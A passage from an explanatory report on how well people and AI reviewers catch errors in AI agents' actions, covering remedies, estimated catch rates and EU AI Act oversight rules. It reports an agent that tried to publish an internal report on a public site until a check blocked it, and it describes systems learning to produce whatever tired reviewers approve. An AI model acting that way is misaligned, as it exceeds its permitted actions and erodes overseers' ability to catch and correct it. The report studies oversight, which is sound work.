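False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore usually recognize a false assurance, but it seldom checked for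 one during an ordinary review.

The remedies also had mixed results with these models. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having the model reach a verdict before seeing the notes, a version of cognitive forcing, added only 5 percentage points. A separate step that checked every claim and listed the false ones raised the detection rate from 54% to 66%. The same step raised the rate of a second model, qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

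The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews in which its instructions understated the error rate as 3%. This was reasonable given the false figure, because the instructions put a full check at 27 minutes and a missed error at 600, so at a 3% error rate a check would save only 18 minutes on average. Adding an instruction to treat the figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

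Whenever it looked up the relevant line, it corrected the error. Both experiments therefore suggest that errors were missed more because of skipped checks than because of poor judgement. Neither tested whether a language model also checks less after a long run of correct output, since Lijo's reviewer learned the error rate from its instructions, not from experience.

### How the remedies compare

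| Remedy | Who the reviewers were | Effect on catching errors | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | People recruited online | About 9 points better, but only 3 in the experiment with a no-AI group | Almost none on an easy task | Moderate, for a small benefit |
| Cognitive forcing | Crowd workers, people recruited online, doctors and medical students | 19 points better in the best-known test, with no clear benefit in later ones | More time, and perhaps more good advice rejected | Mixed |
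| Explanations | Mostly non-experts | Helpful when they make checking easier | Reading time, and sometimes too much trust | Moderate when they ease checking, weak in general |
| Two candidate answers | Members of the public | No significant gain when the AI was wrong | More to read | Weak (one study) |
| Accountability | Students and airline pilots | Fewer errors among students, no clear effect among pilots | May discourage people from overruling the AI | Weak |
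| Training that includes failures | 24 people in a simulation | More checking, with an uncertain effect on catches | Possible distrust of a good system | Weak |
| Planted errors | Laboratory volunteers, airport screeners and office workers | Bursts with feedback helped in the laboratory, while workplace gains are small or untested | Review time, and probably more false alarms | Moderate in the laboratory, weak at work |
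| Fewer decisions for people | A simulated reviewer, plus clinicians and volunteers | Better in simulation, mixed among people | Depends on the software that makes the other decisions | Weak |
| Separate check of each claim | Two language models | 12 points better for one, 6 (not significant) for the other | Extra computation | Moderate for one model |

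## What the evidence predicts for people overseeing AI agents

Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful commands developers stop in ordinary work when they approve an agent's commands one at a time. A company that wants an estimate has to start from the experiments that most resemble its developers' situation and then allow for the differences.

### The closest evidence

Usage records come from real oversight of AI agents, but they rarely show which approvals were mistakes. The most relevant experiments are those in which a single harmful item appears without warning while the reviewer is busy with something else, because people are much better at catching problems when they are looking for them.

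| Closeness | Evidence | Share of errors caught | Main differences from ordinary work with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic's test with one dangerous command per session | 13.6% overall, about 5% after 50 or more prompts | Testers had nothing to lose, and their expertise is uncertain |
| 2 | Supervision of search feeds with one missed target (Sibley and colleagues) | 34% | Video-like feeds instead of commands |
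| 3 | Hidden defects in an agent's code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39% | One task in three had a hidden defect |
| 4 | Doctors editing AI-drafted replies (Biro and colleagues) | About 33% | Four of 18 drafts were faulty, and there was no agent |
| 5 | Approval of an assistant's requests (Yan; Hossain and colleagues) | 45% to 76% | Judging requests was the only job, and at least 39% were bad |
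| 6 | Search for tools in 1% of pictures (Wolfe and colleagues) | 70% | No automation, no other job and an unmistakable target |

If the coding setting matters more than the lack of warning, the second and third rows would swap places, but this would hardly change the estimate. Averaging all six rows would be a mistake because the last two show how well people find bad items when that is their only task, while a developer approving commands is also trying to finish a program.

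### How ordinary work would change the figure

Dangerous commands are rarer in ordinary work than in the test, where every tester saw one within a single session. A developer may go months without seeing one. The search experiments suggest that this rarity lowers the catch rate, although the rate in the test was already only 13.6%, so it could not fall much further, and the evidence from email is mixed.

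Using an agent for a long time probably lowers the catch rate further, partly because people stop seeing the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off all prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. If a developer's settings let 40% of harmful commands run without a prompt, and the developer catches 13.6% of the rest, the overall catch rate is about 8%. Long use should also teach people which tasks an agent does badly, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to how many hidden defects people fixed.

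In that experiment, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of defects that beginners did. Developers who can read shell commands should therefore do better than the testers, if some of the testers couldn't read them. The gain may be modest, since security specialists accepted a coding tool's insecure suggestions about as often as other developers did, and expertise helps only if the reviewer looks at the part with the problem.

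Higher stakes should raise the catch rate, but it is unclear by how much. The regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work more closely, but one of them also said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Important work often has a deadline, so time pressure can offset the extra care. Manual approval also failed to prevent some serious harm in the real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic examined, where users presumably cared about their files.

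The figure falls when errors are harder to see. In the browser game, players caught 47% of threats hidden in the activity log and 72% of similar threats not hidden there. The same proportional drop would reduce the testers' 13.6% to about 9%. Errors may be even harder to see outside software. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that people can check software by running it and that its errors surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to verify it.

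The worst case is an opponent who deliberately disguises the action and waits until the reviewer has answered fifty prompts. The same reduction would then lower 5% to about 3%.

### The prediction

A developer who answers prompts while doing other work and has no warning would probably catch about 15% of plainly dangerous commands, with a range of 5% to 40%. The low end is the testers' rate after fifty prompts, and the high end assumes that real stakes and better knowledge together triple the testers' overall rate. The developer would probably catch about 5% of harmful actions chosen to resemble the routine work around them, with a range from almost zero to 20%.

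Both ranges are judgements based mostly on the closest test, which was run for a company that sells the alternative to manual approval. Sampling error in that test is only about two percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from applying its result to other people doing other work. A particular company's true rate has perhaps a one in four chance of falling outside the range, and is more likely to fall above it than below. If independent researchers repeated the test with developers working on their own projects and found that the developers caught half the commands, the estimate for plain dangers should move most of the way to 50%.

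The fifty good commands may explain little of why a developer misses a dangerous fifty-first, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers caught fewer as the session went on, though that decline may have had other causes. Judging by the decline, a developer's chance of catching a dangerous command by the fifty-first is probably at least a third of what it was on the first few, and may not have fallen at all. Restarting the session every hour would therefore not prevent most of the misses.

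A person should do far better when they judge a few flagged requests, have time to look at each, and know that many are bad. For that job, 50% to 75% is a more sensible starting estimate.

### Adding reviewers and testing them

If one reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a company might ask three people to review each action and let any of them stop it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one catches a harmful action is

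1 − (1 − 0.136)³ = 35.5%

That is still poor, since it would take about fifteen such reviewers to match the 89% that Anthropic's automated check caught. If each reviewer had already seen fifty prompts and caught only 5%, three together would catch 14%, about what one average tester caught. More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly refuses 3% of harmless actions, three together refuse almost 9%.

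People also tend to miss the same things. Suppose a fifth of harmful commands are obvious, and each reviewer catches 50% of those but only 4.5% of the rest. Each still catches 13.6% overall, but three together catch 28%, instead of the 35.5% they would catch if their misses were independent. Reviewers may also check less because they expect someone else to do it. Students who worked in pairs in Skitka's flight simulation missed as many events as students working alone.

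Before relying on any reviewer, the company should measure the catch rate with planted errors. To measure a rate *r* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*²

tests. For a rate near 14% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is 185. With only 20 tests, the margin would be about 15 points, too wide to distinguish a nearly useless check from one that stops a quarter of harmful actions.

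If the company plants one error per 1,000 prompts so that errors stay rare, 185 tests require 185,000 prompts. Fifty developers who each answer 100 prompts a day would take 37 working days. But the formula assumes independent results, and a careless person tends to fail repeatedly. If each person takes ten tests and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many tests, or 518. Because of the first-failure effect, an estimate of how people respond to a real surprise should use only each person's first test, which means testing 185 people. Companies with fewer people to test would have to pool their results.

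Asking reviewers how confident they are is much easier but nearly useless for detecting missed defects. In the first round of the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers rated their confidence in their solutions at an average of 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the hidden defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. A manager who counted keystrokes in activity logs might mistake careful reading for idleness, because people who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for people who missed one. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably identified the misses.

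Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect but missed another rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, on the task where they had succeeded. Such ratings might help a person notice a lapse, but if an employer rewarded high ratings, everyone would soon report them.

### Which decisions to give to people

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that relies on human review should use a measured catch rate. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions a year and an automated check stops 89. If reviewers are assumed to catch 90% of the remaining 11, about one should get through. But the testers caught only 5% of the commands that Anthropic's check had allowed, and at that rate about ten would get through. The company should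 also use the low end of its measurement, so if it measures a catch rate of 14% with a margin of error of five points, it should claim no more than 9%.

Human review is most useful when people make few decisions, the decisions matter and the evidence is easy to read. The testers refused six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the automated check would have allowed. At that rate, if one action in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer spends five seconds on every action, each harmful action the reviewer catches that the check would miss takes roughly 240 hours of review. If reviewers instead receive only requests of which one in 20 is harmful, spend a minute on each and catch half the harmful ones, each catch takes 40 minutes.

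Some products already sort decisions by consequence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three tiers in Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person to change the details of an action or add information. That requires more thought than clicking "approve", but the *Consensus* doesn't report how often people catch errors with either design.

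The amount of work people must review also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second was presumably better at indicating which outputs were doubtful. A company that compared the two only by accuracy would miss that the second needs about a quarter less review.

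Another part of Yan's experiment shows that asking people to decide less often is not enough by itself. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants set rules for actions such as spending money or deleting files, choosing whether the assistant could always take them, never take them or had to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people asked to approve every action. But they blocked only 40% of the actions that overreached, compared with 60% in the other group.

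Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so most of that overreach was not the result of careless rules. Setting a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. The comparison was also not fully randomized, because Yan added people to the rule-setting group after the first round of recruitment. Still, a company should not assume that fewer prompts will get closer attention.

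#### Showing the effect of an action

A reviewer can judge a deletion more easily from a list of the files it will remove than from the command that removes them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that frequent, uninformative permission prompts drive users to allow everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes signs of trouble that are hidden, late or scattered across several systems from signs that are in front of a reviewer who fails to notice them. Training can help only with the failure to notice.

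More information can also increase confidence without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with large effects when the display listed the agent's steps and summarised them along the way. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that tested the new display only for speed or user satisfaction would have counted it as a success.

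#### What a clean record is worth

A long record of safe actions is useful evidence about accidents but, as in the inspection game, weak evidence about an action that an attacker or the system itself chooses. For example, an agent's 5,000 safe test runs are almost no evidence about whether its first transfer of customer data will be safe. Companies should therefore decide how closely to review an action based on what it could do.

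### The case for keeping people involved

People do catch some things that automated checks miss. The six commands that only the testers refused were a small gain, but avoiding six disasters could justify a lot of manual review. An automated check can also fail for everyone at once. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one AI model can spread to all the products that rely on it. An attacker who finds a way past a widely used classifier can use the same method against every customer, while individual reviewers differ and some will be suspicious.

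A developer's review fails differently from the first classifier, which is a good reason to have a second kind of check. But it doesn't show that the second check should be a tired developer's review, because a different classifier, or limits on which files an agent can reach, would also fail differently from the first.

The better argument for human oversight is that people have information the system lacks. When an agent inside Anthropic could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do. The check could detect a risky destination, but the user knew who the report was for. This knowledge is easier to apply to a whole plan, which may be one reason Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands.

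*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly argues that human oversight adds judgement and authority, but that how much people can oversee depends on their workload and the evidence available to them. It cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. About two thirds ran for no more than ten steps before a person intervened. For most of those systems, removing people would remove the main check before anyone had shown that a replacement worked.

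Someone also has to be accountable for the result, and a person who can stop an agent has real power even if they rarely notice a bad command. But being responsible doesn't enable a reviewer to tell what a command will do, so a company that blames developers for approving one unreadable line among hundreds doesn't make the next approval safer. It makes more sense to hold people responsible for decisions they have time to consider and can understand, such as which files an agent may touch.

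### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

The prediction treats a reviewer's ability as fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do their own work while supervising the agent, which produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow. The user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become less able to recognise mistakes.

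Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If tired users approve bad actions and developers treat approval as success, the system learns, without anyone intending it, to produce whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs make careful review less likely, which makes the next round of approvals even less reliable. If users caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, a developer who trained on approvals would count 86% of those commands as good.

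Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but do not demonstrate it. It also depends on developers using approvals uncritically, and they could correct the signal by having someone else audit a sample. The claim about lost skill rests partly on people's own reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures whether people catch fewer errors. The Polish endoscopy study gives more direct evidence, though it compared different groups of patients. If supervising agents quickly damaged people's judgement, heavy users should have fixed fewer defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Dissanayake and colleagues detected no such difference, but 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss, and heavy users may have been better programmers to begin with.

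The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. That difference is real but doesn't show that people cannot adapt. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more, which may be a form of adaptation, though nobody knows whether it catches as much harm as approving each action.

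The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they expect a worn-out reviewer to use them poorly. The display that raised confidence without raising accuracy supports their doubt. The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet built such systems, and that training on human preferences cannot solve the problem if the preferences come from people who have stopped checking.

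Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors and giving anyone who misses them a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also propose regular practice without AI and a separate reviewer who gains nothing from approval. They point out that breaks, rotations and planted errors do not depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. That is an advantage over telling people to be careful. A separate reviewer would be hard to provide for a coding agent, because the person answering the prompts is usually the one who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking properly.

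### What official texts assume

The *International AI Safety Report* treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The possible remedies they mention include greater accountability and "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests its employees for over-reliance. They also acknowledge that researchers have little access to records of real use and few studies that follow people over time.

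Their summary overstates some of the evidence. They write that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour, but Beck's experiment, their main example, found no effect of what people saw first. They also cite that experiment for the finding that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort, but omit that the same people also rejected fewer correct figures. They probably understate another result, a 6% fall in clinicians' ability to find tumours after three months with AI. If this is the Polish study, as seems likely, the rate fell six percentage points from 28.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

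The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside that class. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act uses.

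General warnings that an AI can be wrong have only a small effect, which suggests that being aware of the risk gives reviewers little protection. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require anyone to measure that share. A regulator could still argue that oversight is not effective if reviewers miss most of the errors planted to test them.

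*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, largely controls the context. For example, it decides whether a reviewer handles 20 cases a day or 400, however good the provider's warning is. Article 14 allows for measures that the deployer carries out, but the provider has to identify them before selling the system.

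For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, the Act also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Member states and the EU can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Separate verification is sensible because it stops one person from relying on the other. It will help less when a wrong match looks convincing, because both people may then make the same mistake.

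These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules this year, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so they still have time to include a measured catch rate in their definition of effective oversight.
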